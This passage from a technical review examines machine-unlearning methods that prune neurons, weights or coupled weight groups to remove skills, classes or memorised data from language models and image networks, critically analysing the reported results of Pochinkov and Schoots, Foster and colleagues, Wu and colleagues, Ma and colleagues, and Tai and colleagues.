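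- Frequency is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero.
- Mean absolute activation is the average size of the activation, ignoring its sign.
- Root mean square is the square root of the average squared activation, which gives more weight to rare, large values.
- Standard deviation is how much the activation varies around its own average.

The score of a neuron is then

importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε),

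where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest scores go first.

The table shows three neurons with invented activations on four tokens of code and four of ordinary text. The last four columns give their scores, calculated without ε.

| Neuron | On code | On text | Frequency | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
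| A | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.04 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

B looks as specialised in code as A when measured by frequency, but useless for code when measured by standard deviation, because its activation on code never changes. C has the highest score on three measures although it is almost inactive, so deleting it would probably achieve little. A larger ε corrects this. With ε = 0.1, the scores for mean absolute activation are 5.7 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.91 for C. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly used mean absolute activation, which worked most reliably across their models.

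All four measures are based on a neuron's activity, and none takes into account its outgoing weights or the loss. A neuron could be very active on code and still have almost no effect on the answer, so the evidence that the chosen neurons matter has to come from deleting them.

In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the feed-forward neurons (described below) in 50 steps of 2% each, until none remained. Between steps, they ran both samples through the damaged model and recalculated every score, because other parts of a network can take over from a deleted part. For example, if deleting A raised B's activation on code from 2 to 3, B's score would rise from 1 to 1.5.

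In one OPT model, ranking the neurons once at the start worked slightly better in the early steps than recalculating the ranking, though the difference could be due to chance. Late in the process, however, deleting more neurons in the order of that fixed ranking sometimes improved performance on code. A neuron's effect on coding therefore depended on which other neurons remained, which a score that rates each neuron separately can't capture.

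### Removing code from a language model

Pochinkov and Schoots tested several sizes of four language model families: OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. The largest model had about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. The forget set was program code, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, with the GitHub code removed. Accuracy was the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

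In the largest OPT model, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When the drop on code reached about 80%, the drop on general text was 20%. The early deletions reduced accuracy on code about seven times as much as accuracy on general text, and the later ones about three times as much. In the same model, perplexity rose 64-fold on code when it doubled on general text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and 64 is 2⁶, so the loss rose about six times as much on code as on general text.

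These are the paper's strongest results for language, and they show that neurons differ in their importance to coding, with no sharp boundary between coding neurons and the rest. Coding and general accuracy both fell fairly smoothly from early on. If coding had its own neurons, the first steps would have removed it while general accuracy stayed level. Part of the fall on general text may come from the data, because Pochinkov and Schoots excluded only text labelled as from GitHub, so the retain set probably still contained some code.

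When the researchers left out the 50 most common tokens, the difference between code and general text grew slightly, so the drop on code was not just a failure to predict brackets and line breaks. They left open whether the pruned models had lost knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. They expected pruning to remove a skill more thoroughly than other ways of controlling a model, but left it to future work to test whether further training brings the skill back.

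The method separated code from general text more easily than it separated Python from other programming languages, as one would expect if programming languages share neurons. In image classifiers, it separated recognising birds well from recognising everything else.

### Feed-forward and attention neurons

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. The attention layers contain the attention heads, and the feed-forward layers process each token separately. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned neurons in each kind of layer. They compared the drop in accuracy on code with the drop on general text at each of the 50 steps and recorded the largest difference.

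| Largest difference (points) | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Because each figure is the maximum over many steps, even random deletion can score above zero. When the models had to forget general text and keep code instead, some methods of choosing attention neurons did worse than random selection. The feed-forward advantage is also specific to this pair of tasks and may not hold for others.

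Deleting whole attention heads separated skills less well than deleting individual attention neurons. On a different accuracy measure, after 20 steps, the differences were 15 to 19 points for heads and 35 to 38 for neurons. The neurons within a head evidently do different things.

The single attention neuron may not be a natural unit either. No activation function (a step that, for instance, turns negative values into zero) acts on these neurons individually, so one can replace them with mixtures of each other without changing the model's output. Pochinkov and Schoots did this with a standard matrix factorisation, and pruning the mixtures worked about as well as pruning the original neurons. Feed-forward neurons do have an activation function, which may make training more likely to align a useful quantity with a single neuron.

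Image generators show a similar difference between layers. *Forget-It-All* (2026), which prunes a generator to remove several concepts at once, reports the best results from pruning the second set of weights in the feed-forward layers. Pruning attention weights either badly damaged the images or left traces of the concepts. The paper also found that keeping a small share of the neurons that respond to no particular concept markedly improved the images. Selecting neurons by their activity on a concept can evidently include general-purpose neurons.

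### Image classes and toxic text

Pochinkov and Schoots also removed single classes from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where retraining gives a standard of comparison. The table includes selective synaptic dampening, a method that reduces individual weights. Membership here is the share of the forget set that an attack identifies as training data, so a low figure means that the attack mostly failed. (Jia and colleagues counted the other way round.)

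| | Rocket: retain accuracy | Rocket: forget accuracy | Rocket: membership | Mushroom: retain accuracy | Mushroom: forget accuracy | Mushroom: membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Retrained model | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 89.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Synaptic dampening | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

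Selective pruning lowered accuracy on the other classes by less than half a point, a much smaller drop than removing coding ability from OPT caused. But forgetting a class is an easier test, because the classifier only has to stop outputting one label out of a hundred. It could do that while retaining most of the information it learned about rockets.

For toxic language, the forget set was abusive comments on news sites and the retain set was civil ones. Deleting 6.5% of GPT-2 Large's attention neurons reduced the toxic share of 1,000 generated comments from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier fine-tuning method had reduced the toxic share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity.

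Llama 2, with seven billion weights, produced toxic comments 1.5% of the time, and none after Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. Its accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. That is a good result, though it rests on about 15 comments. After two such steps, they sometimes hit what they call "critical neurons", and MMLU accuracy fell to zero while perplexity passed 100,000. The number of comments above the toxicity threshold stayed at zero, so that measure did not distinguish a ruined model from a successfully pruned one. They suspect that these neurons have very large activations, which the model's normalisation steps depend on.

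### Whether dropout makes neurons specialise

OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa all separated code from general text better than Pythia did. One difference is that those three families were trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1, while Pythia used none. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The result surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to spread each skill over redundant neurons and make it harder to remove. They suggest that dropout instead makes neurons more specialised, and that adding it to attention neurons might make those easier to separate too.

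Comparing model families can't establish this, since only one of them lacks dropout and they differ in many other ways. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models that run attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, encode word positions differently from Galactica, and were trained on the whole Pile, including GitHub. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on selected parts of the Pile that did not include GitHub. OPT had probably seen much less code than Pythia, and that alone might have left coding less mixed up with everything else. OPT also used a different activation function from the other three.

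Dropout was not confined to the feed-forward layers either. OPT used it everywhere except on the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and the *Galactica* (2022) paper reports attention dropout at the same rate. If dropout alone caused specialisation, the attention neurons of these models should have gained from it as well. (Attention dropout usually switches off links between tokens and not single neurons, so a narrower version of the explanation could survive.)

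The sizes of the differences don't fit the dropout explanation well either. Feed-forward pruning beat attention pruning by 31 points in OPT, 17 in RoBERTa and 11 in Galactica, although all three models use the same dropout rate. That 20-point range is wider than the gap of about 11 points between Galactica and Pythia, so something other than dropout must matter a lot.

Pochinkov and Schoots support their explanation with Edoardo Pona's blog post *Superposition and Dropout*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Pona found that dropout generally reduced superposition in very small networks, with some exceptions, but had not tested transformers and expected their behavior to be more complex. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also found a reduction, with dropout cutting the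 effective number of features in small networks by up to half. They interpret it differently, proposing that with dropout each feature occupies several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout reduces superposition but spreads each feature more widely, and deleting one might require removing more neurons.

The closest thing to a controlled test also points away from the dropout explanation. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained the same architectures with and without dropout, then used two methods to edit facts in their BERT models, which fill in missing words. One method worked slightly better on the model trained without dropout, and the other showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. The effect was tiny, since the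 first method succeeded more than 99% of the time on both models, and editing a fact is not the same as deleting a skill. They also trained Pythia-type models with and without dropout, and selectively pruning those pairs would be a fair test of the idea.

### Reducing weights instead of deleting neurons

Selective synaptic dampening looks for specialisation in single weights. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, estimate a weight's importance from the diagonal of the Fisher information, the measure that Fisher forgetting also uses. They argue that zeroing every weight with some importance to the forget set would ruin the model, because most of those weights matter to the retain set too. So they select a weight only if

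importance on the forget set > α × importance on all the training data,

and then multiply it by

β = λ × importance on all the training data / importance on the forget set,

or by 1 if β is larger than 1. The constants α and λ set how strict the selection is and how strong the reduction.

The method is meant to reduce moderately specialised weights a little and highly specialised ones a lot, but in practice its settings make it nearly the same as pruning. On the CIFAR datasets with ResNet-18, Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1, so each selected weight lost more than 90% of its size. A weight nine times as important to the forget set as to the whole training data was unchanged, while one eleven times as important shrank to an eleventh of its size. On a dataset of faces, with α = 50 and λ = 0.1, selected weights lost at least 99.8%.

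Forgetting the rocket class of CIFAR-100 required changing only 1.7% of ResNet-18's weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, still above the retrained model's 72.8%. This is decent evidence that some weights matter far more to one class than to the rest, but weaker evidence about neurons, because the 1.7% could be scattered across most of the network's neurons. The method rates weights using the diagonal of the Fisher information, which leaves out functional coupling, so each weight is rated as if the others stayed fixed.

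The results were worse when the forget set resembled the remaining data. Foster and colleagues removed pictures of the sea from a version of CIFAR in which the sea is part of a larger category. A retrained ResNet-18 still put 91.5% of the sea pictures in the right category, since it had learned the category from other scenes. After dampening, the figure was 75.4%. Although the selected weights had passed a strict test for specialisation, they evidently had some general function too.

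*SIMU* (2025) makes a similar compromise in language models. It identifies the neurons that contribute most to the forget set and retrains only those, which preserves performance on the retain set better than updating the whole model.

### Private phone numbers

A phone number is much narrower than a skill, so a few neurons might store it and little else. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for such "privacy neurons" in a BERT model that had memorised details from emails at the energy company Enron. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, and at each step measured how strongly a small change would affect the probability of the private text. The neuron's score is the sum of these effects multiplied by its activation. Unlike the score in selective pruning, this score measures the neuron's influence on the answer.

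They then set the 200 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons, to zero. They measured memorisation by exposure, which depends on where the true phone number ranks when the model orders all possible numbers by probability. Each point of exposure lost means the true number is twice as far down that ranking. For 20 phone numbers, average exposure fell from 15.7 to 9.8, while perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. A model never trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.6, so much of the memorisation survived.

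The control experiment weakens the case for privacy neurons. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced exposure from 15.5 to 12.5, more than half the reduction from deleting the privacy neurons. Deleting the privacy neurons still lowered the true number's rank much more, about 54-fold compared with 8-fold. But almost any damage seems to impair exact recall of a phone number.

Wu and colleagues also tested different prompt wordings on phone numbers that had followed "Contact me at" in the training emails. Deleting the neurons reduced exposure from 12.5 to 9.8 when the prompt used that phrase, but only from 13.0 to 12.8 when it used "You can call me at". The wording should have mattered much less if the deleted neurons had stored the numbers. More likely, many of them connected a particular phrase to a number stored elsewhere.

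The method also failed on large batches. With 1,000 private items and 2,000 deleted neurons, exposure fell only from 8.3 to 8.0, and perplexity rose to 3.81. The batch version counts how many items have each neuron among their highest-scoring, which probably favours neurons that many items share over those specific to one.

### Neurons that serve several skills

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried selective pruning on newer models and a harder pair of skills, Python programming and school mathematics. Pruning removed mathematics and kept programming. Trying to remove programming and keep mathematics failed completely, and the models produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of their neurons, a few dozen in a model of this size. Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that both skills use. Critical neurons like those found in Llama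 2 are another possible explanation, since deleting one of those would damage every skill.

They also examined two neurons in a small Gemma model and found that both responded most strongly to programming terms but were also active on numbers. Two neurons are very little evidence, and a neuron can have a main function along with lesser ones. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded that neurons mainly specialise in one function. They also found that the grouping of neurons into modules settles early in training, before the functions of individual neurons do.

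In *Modularity in Transformers*, a follow-up study of selective pruning, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) mapped which skills share neurons. They pruned Mistral 7B, a language model, until accuracy on one kind of text fell by about 20%, then tested it on the other kinds. Accuracy on related subjects often fell too. Pruning neurons to reduce accuracy on biomedical research papers also cut accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original level. Less intuitively, pruning that targeted philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, but left accuracy on the philosophy papers at 78%. In an image classifier, pruning became much less selective when they aimed for an 80% drop.

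Pochinkov and colleagues also scored neurons in untrained, randomly weighted copies of both models. Pairs of subjects that shared many selected neurons in the trained model tended to share many in the untrained one, although training shifted the pattern and often increased the overlap between similar subjects. An untrained model has no skills, so its overlaps must come from the inputs and the architecture. Code and prose use different tokens, which activate different neurons even in a random network. A high score therefore does not by itself show that training placed a skill in that neuron.

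Li and colleagues conclude that deletion is too crude for neurons with several functions, and offer two alternatives. The first, Neuron Adjust, estimates the normal range of each neuron's input for each skill. When an input looks more typical of the unwanted skill, the method may shift it towards the range for the other skill, with a probability that depends on how typical it is. This worked for some skills, but making a model forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also harmed one or more other languages.

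The second, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in a layer together. In the last layer of Llama 3, a box around the average activations for mathematics could contain the activations for every mathematics question and no programming question. When the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the method stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid. For most skills, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80% and performance elsewhere by less than 10%.

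This is better separation than pruning achieved, but it removes nothing from the model, and it supports only the weaker claim that skills have distinguishable activation patterns. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 2 on mathematics, and 2 and 1 on programming. The two patterns are easy to tell apart, yet both neurons take part in both skills, so deleting either neuron would affect both skills.

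More recent work also looks for skills in combinations of neurons. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) first locates the parts of a language model that a hazardous ability operates through. It then estimates a subspace, which is a set of directions that can each involve many neurons, and changes the model in that subspace. This kept about 95% of general performance across three model families, though the paper leaves permanent deletion as an open problem.

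## The view that coupled weights are the right unit to remove

Selective pruning deletes neurons, and synaptic dampening shrinks single weights. Tai and colleagues instead prune groups of weights that must be removed together for the layers to still fit. They score each group on the forget set and the retain set, and target the groups that matter most to the forget set. The groups come from compression research, where they solve an engineering problem. But they carry no information about what a network has learned, so any claim about where it stored something has to rest on the scores.

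### How the dependency graph finds a group

Suppose a network has three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Its first weight matrix is 4×3, with a row for each hidden neuron, and its second is 2×4, with a column for each hidden neuron. Deleting one hidden neuron removes a row of three weights, a bias and a column of two weights, six parameters in all. The matrices shrink to 3×3 and 2×3, and their dimensions still match.

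Deleting only part of the group can have the same effect on the outputs. If an engineer sets just the outgoing column to zero, the neuron no longer influences anything, but it still responds to its inputs as before, and anyone who has the weights can read its activation. Setting just the row and the bias to zero also silences the neuron, provided that its activation function turns zero into zero. But the column stays, and with some activation functions further training can revive the neuron through it. For example, GELU, a common choice in language models, has a slope of one half at zero, so gradients still reach the incoming weights. Deleting the whole group avoids both problems, which is a good reason to treat it as one unit.

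In larger networks a single deletion can spread through many layers, and Fang and colleagues built the dependency graph to trace it automatically. Linking whole layers would not work, because a weight matrix can lose either a row or a column, and these are different deletions. So they split every layer into an input and an output, and apply two rules:

- Link the output of a layer to the input of any layer it feeds, since both refer to the same signals.
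- Link a layer's own input and output if they share a pruning scheme, meaning that deleting a channel from one deletes the same numbers as deleting it from the other.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, satisfies the second rule because one scale and one shift serve both the incoming and the outgoing channel. A weight matrix does not satisfy it, so a deletion passes through a normalisation layer and stops at the next weight matrix. The algorithm starts anywhere in the graph and follows links until it finds no more, and everything it has reached is one group. Adding batch normalisation after the first layer of the small network would raise the group from six numbers to eight.

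A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, entry by entry, so both must have the same number of channels. For example, each block in a chain might take in four channels, process them with three hidden neurons, and add four channels back. Deleting a hidden neuron removes nine parameters (four incoming weights, a bias and four outgoing weights), all from one block. Deleting one of the four shared channels removes seven parameters from every block in the chain, because each block reads that channel and writes to it.

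### Whether the weights in a group belong together

Compression works best if all the weights in a deleted group are unimportant. Fang and colleagues found that training image networks with a separate penalty on each layer's weights left few whole groups small, since a channel's weights could be near zero in one layer and large in another. To make the weights in a group consistently small, they had to train with a penalty on whole groups, which was up to 16 times as strong for the least important channels as for the most important.

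They also compared scoring whole groups with scoring each convolutional layer alone, in five networks trained on CIFAR-100. When every layer lost the same share of its channels, the choice changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points. It mattered much more when the scores also determined how many channels each layer lost. In VGG-19, average accuracy was then 70.6% with group scores, 40.6% with single-layer scores and 69.1% with random choice. The single-layer scores sometimes cut a layer down to one channel, which ruined the network. Grouping therefore helped mainly with deciding how many channels to remove from each layer.

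### Coupled weights in a language model

*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) extended the approach to language models. It removes a neuron if the neuron's only input comes from a removed neuron, or if its only output goes to one. In LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, this rule produces three kinds of group, which are a feed-forward neuron with its weights, an attention head, and a channel of the vector that residual connections carry through the model. A channel's group includes weights from every layer.

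The table gives results for the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA after pruning removed about 20% of its weights. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, on which guessing would score about 36%. The fine-tuning took three hours.

| | Perplexity | Accuracy | Perplexity after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.6 | 63.3 | | |
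| Heads and feed-forward neurons, chosen by score | 19.1 | 56.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 |
| Heads and feed-forward neurons, chosen at random | 27.5 | 52.7 | | |
| Channels through all layers, chosen by score | 74.6 | 45.4 | 22.0 | 55.6 |
| Each matrix pruned by its own scores | 68,378 | 38.3 | 13,307 | 38.1 |

Ignoring the groups destroyed the model, and fine-tuning could not repair it. The likely cause is that the surviving signals reached the wrong weights. Ma and colleagues warn that partial pruning misaligns the signals between layers in this way. Suppose an engineer removes the first neuron's row from the first matrix of the small network and the fourth neuron's column from the second. The signals from neurons two, three and four then arrive at the columns meant for neurons one, two and three. This would happen in any network, whatever its training had stored and wherever it had stored it, so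 the damage is weaker evidence that coupled weights belong together than it appears.

Removing randomly chosen groups raised perplexity from 12.6 to only 27.5, while removing carefully chosen weights without regard to the groups raised it to 68,378. This supports this reading, because keeping the two halves of each neuron matched mattered far more than identifying the important neurons.

The results for channels show that a group can also be too broad. Ma and colleagues found that the first and last layers matter most to the model, and every channel group includes weights from both. The architecture couples these weights even though they have different functions in different layers. If information about a person affected only a few layers, deleting a channel would also damage all the other layers.

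Even a small group is hard to score. Ma and colleagues estimate each weight's importance from gradients on ten short text samples, in some versions with a diagonal approximation to the Hessian, and usually sum these estimates over the group. The sum leaves out functional coupling inside the group, which is almost certain to be strong there. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight w, one outgoing weight v and no activation function, so that it passes on vwx for an input x. Deleting either weight makes the product zero, and so does deleting both, so adding two separate estimates counts the same effect twice.

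One of their alternatives uses only the score of the last part of the group, which avoids the double counting. It did better than the sum on three classification tests, but gave a perplexity of 130, compared with 66 for the sum. The dependency graph lists the members of a group but doesn't show how their effects combine, so it doesn't help with this choice.

### Why the graph cannot show where anything was learned

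Structural couplings depend only on the architecture, so the two rules of the dependency graph don't use training examples or weight values. Ma and colleagues use their text samples when establishing the dependencies, but their rule depends only on which neurons are connected, so different samples should give the same groups.

*Structurally Prune Anything* (Wang, Rachwan and colleagues, 2024) provides a practical test. Its method marks one channel as deleted, then passes the mark through the network's operations to find every other channel that must be removed with it. This works even on an untrained network, which has not yet learned anything to locate. The method uses importance scores in a later step, and Wang and colleagues say that the best way to combine them within a group of coupled channels varies from model to model.

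A network retrained without the forget set has the same dependency graph as the original, so the graph contains none of the difference that unlearning is meant to remove. The graph also gives no reason to delete one group before another. In the small network, it only identifies four groups of six numbers, one group for each hidden neuron.

### A score for each group

PruneForget, the method of Tai and colleagues, adds the missing information with a sensitivity score. For each group it computes

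S = √( F / (R + ε) ),

where F is the sum of the squared gradients over all the weights in the group on the forget set, R is the same sum on the retain set, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For R they use the ordinary loss. For F they use the distance between the network's predicted class probabilities and a uniform guess, so F is large if small changes to the group would strongly affect how far the network is from guessing on the forget set.

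The group score uses gradients, so it reflects both how active a neuron is and how much its output affects the loss, whereas selective pruning measures only activity. On a single example, the gradient of an outgoing weight is the neuron's activation times the error signal at the unit the weight feeds into. The gradient of an incoming weight is that weight's input times the error signal backpropagated to the neuron.

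Adding up over the group can change which neuron goes first. The numbers below are invented.

| Neuron | F, incoming | F, outgoing | R, incoming | R, outgoing | Score from incoming weights only | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A is more specialised in the forget set than B when only their incoming weights are compared. Comparing the whole group of coupled weights reverses the ranking, because A's outgoing weights matter much more to the retain set.

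Tai and colleagues then divide each score by the median score and add 1. A typical group ends up with 2, and a group ten times as sensitive with 11. They use this adjusted score, S′, in a pipeline of three stages:

1. Sparse training continues for 100 epochs on ResNet-18. It lowers the loss on the retain set, raises the loss on the forget set, and shrinks each group with a force proportional to S′.
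2. Pruning divides the usual importance of each group, here the sum of its squared weights, by S′ and deletes the groups with the lowest results. A group with an S′ of 11 goes before a typical one unless its squared weights add up to more than 5.5 times as much.
3. Fine-tuning restores accuracy on the retain set for another 100 epochs, with occasional steps that raise the loss on the forget set.

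The steps that raise the loss stop permanently once the network does no better on the forget set than uniform guessing. The pruning method has no sparse-training stage for the Swin transformer, so only the last two stages apply.

### Comparison with a retrained and pruned network

The table compares PruneForget with the baseline that Tai and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned without an unlearning objective. The reference is again the network they retrained and then pruned. The gap is the average difference in accuracy across the forget, retain and test sets, and the divergence is the difference in predicted probabilities.

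| Network and forget set | Gap, baseline | Gap, PruneForget | Divergence, baseline | Divergence, PruneForget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random 10% | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-18, random 50% | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-18, one class | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18, five classes | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Swin transformer, random 10% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
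| Swin transformer, random 50% | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The baseline seems to have been fine-tuned on the retain set alone, although the paper's general description of pruning has the network fine-tuned on the training data, which would include the forget set. The baseline failed completely on forgotten classes. When the forget set was a random 10% of CIFAR-10, it classified every retain image correctly but got 5.15% of the forget set wrong, close to its test error of 5.85%. If fine-tuning had included the forget set, the baseline should have classified nearly all of those images correctly too. Its running time also fell nearly in proportion to the size of the retain set. When the forget set grew from a tenth to half of CIFAR-10, the retain set shrank from 45,000 to 25,000 images, or to 56%, and the running time fell from 984 to 556 seconds, or to 57%.

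The table therefore measures what PruneForget adds to pruning followed by long fine-tuning on the retain set. It adds almost nothing when the model has to forget whole classes. For random images, it clearly improves the match in accuracy on ResNet-18, but not always. When Tai and colleagues deleted 70% of the channels and the model had to forget half of the data, the baseline had a gap of 0.08 and PruneForget had a gap of 0.44.

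Pruning combined with long fine-tuning can evidently erase a lot without any other step. The pruned baseline reached an error of 5.15%, against a target of 6.03%. In a separate comparison without pruning, plain fine-tuning left an error of only 0.10% on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, against 4.38% for a retrained network. These results don't show how much of the difference comes from the missing channels and how much from the extra training.

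PruneForget does slightly worse than the baseline on divergence in all six rows. Divergence is a more demanding test than the gap, because two networks can have the same accuracy and still differ on individual images. Two networks retrained from different random starting weights would also differ somewhat, but Tai and colleagues don't report by how much, so it is unclear whether 0.25 is a poor match or the normal difference between two retrained networks. Either way, the measure gives no sign that sensitivity scores bring a network closer to a retrained one.

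PruneForget's clearest success was with DiT, a large image generator trained on ImageNet. After the baseline's pruning and fine-tuning, a separate classifier failed to recognise the forgotten class in only 4.4% of the generated images. With PruneForget the figure was 100%, and the quality of other images fell only slightly. Pruning first and then applying SFRon also reached 100%, but badly damaged the other images on average. Retraining DiT would have taken too much computation, so there is no retrained model to compare these results with. PruneForget turned images of the forgotten class into noise, and retraining might not have had so strong an effect. When a smaller generator was retrained, it produced ambiguous objects or objects from other classes instead.

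### Which parts of the method matter

To test the sensitivity score, Tai and colleagues replaced it with other scores and kept the rest of PruneForget. The forget set was a random half of CIFAR-10. The table adds the difference between the average test error and the average forget-set error. If a network retains nothing specific about the forget images, this difference should be close to the reference's 0.20.

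| Score for each group | Forget-set error | Test error | Difference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, then pruned (reference) | 7.60 | 7.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Uniform | 6.11 | 7.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Random | 5.31 | 6.81 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Retain set only | 8.64 | 8.89 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Forget set only | 7.44 | 7.75 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Fisher information | 7.74 | 7.95 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Full sensitivity score | 7.44 | 7.78 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

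Scores computed from data did much better than uniform or random ones, which is the paper's best evidence that the choice of groups to target matters. The choice of data-based score matters much less. The full, forget-set and Fisher scores have average gaps of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.10. These differences are too small to rank the scores, because forget-set error varied by 0.15 to 0.58 points from run to run.

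When Tai and colleagues relied on the retain set alone, the network's error on the forget set was a point above the target, so the network had lost too much. It hardly treated the forget images differently from test images, and it was about a point worse on both. They conclude that relying on the retain set alone impairs forgetting, but the average gap measures both remembering the forget set and losing general accuracy, without separating them.

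A tuning choice affected the gap about as much as the score did. PruneForget takes many training steps on the retain set for each step that raises the loss on the forget set, and Tai and colleagues searched for the best ratio. When half of the data was to be forgotten, ratios of 20, 50, 80 and 100 gave average gaps of 0.70, 0.26, 0.06 and 0.07. They chose 80 for the full score. If they used the same setting for the uniform and random scores, tuning the ratio separately for each might have narrowed those gaps. The search also relied on comparison with the retrained network, and anyone who had that network would not need to unlearn.

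When the stages were added one at a time, the gap fell from 0.78 to 0.41 with the first, to 0.34 with the second and to 0.06 with the third. The second stage, in which the score directly decides what to delete, contributed the least. This is compatible with the score being important, because the first stage has already shrunk the sensitive groups, so an ordinary rule that deletes small groups would remove many of them anyway.

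PruneForget worked best with scores computed once, before any training or pruning. Updating them during the first stage raised the gap from 0.06 to 0.30, and splitting the process into two, five or ten rounds raised it to between 0.31 and 0.41. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every deletion because other neurons can compensate for the deleted ones. Compensation may still matter in PruneForget, since the updated scores used only 20 batches of data at a time and the settings had been tuned for a single round.

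None of these experiments tests whether the coupled group is the right unit of forgetting. That would require scoring single layers or single weights instead of groups, with everything else unchanged. The nearest evidence is the compression test by Fang and colleagues, in which group scores made little difference when each layer lost the same share of channels. PruneForget's main experiments also prune this way, so it may do just as well with simpler scores.

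In a further experiment, Tai and colleagues used the scores to set how much to remove from each layer. PruneForget then kept noticeably more channels in the last part of ResNet-18 than the baseline did. The forget set was a random half of the images, with no subject in common, so this difference is not good evidence of where the network stored the forgotten information.

They also tested LLM-Eraser, a 2025 method for language models that alternates between unlearning and pruning, and uses the forget set to choose what to prune. When they adapted it to ResNet-18 and used it to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the average gap was 13.8 points, mostly because accuracy fell everywhere. They were testing someone else's method on a kind of network it wasn't designed for, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works on language models.

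### Links between channels that serve the same object

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph*, connect weights by their function. They want to make a network forget one kind of object, such as a person, even if most pictures of people also show a bus or a horse. For each layer, they use the gradient averaged over the picture to calculate how strongly each channel affects the network's score for the object. They then select the channels with the strongest effect, the top 5% to 30% in most of their experiments. They argue that one picture per object is enough because pictures of the same object select nearly the same channels.

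The essential graph then links every selected channel in a layer to every selected channel in the next. Ten selected channels followed by twelve give 120 links, even if some of the weights between them are zero. A link means that both channels matter for the same object, so unlike a link in the dependency graph, it depends on what the network learned. But it doesn't measure functional coupling, because Xu and colleagues never test whether the effect of one channel depends on the other.

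To protect the remaining objects, they build such a graph for each object and combine them. With ten objects, a channel gets 10 points if it matters for the object to be forgotten and loses a point for every other object it matters for. Only channels with the full 10 points are removed, so a channel that also matters for two other objects has 8 points and stays. The links don't affect which channels are removed, and deleting all of them would leave the pruned network the same. In practice, the essential graph is a list of channels that matter only for the object to be forgotten, chosen separately in each layer.

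The method worked well on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. Pruning reduced accuracy at detecting a slightly open mouth from 92.5% to zero, while accuracy at detecting baldness fell only from 67.6% to 66.6%. There was no useful retrained network for comparison, because every photograph is labelled for every feature. Removing every photograph labelled for one feature left nothing to train on, so the paper gives retraining a score of zero on everything.

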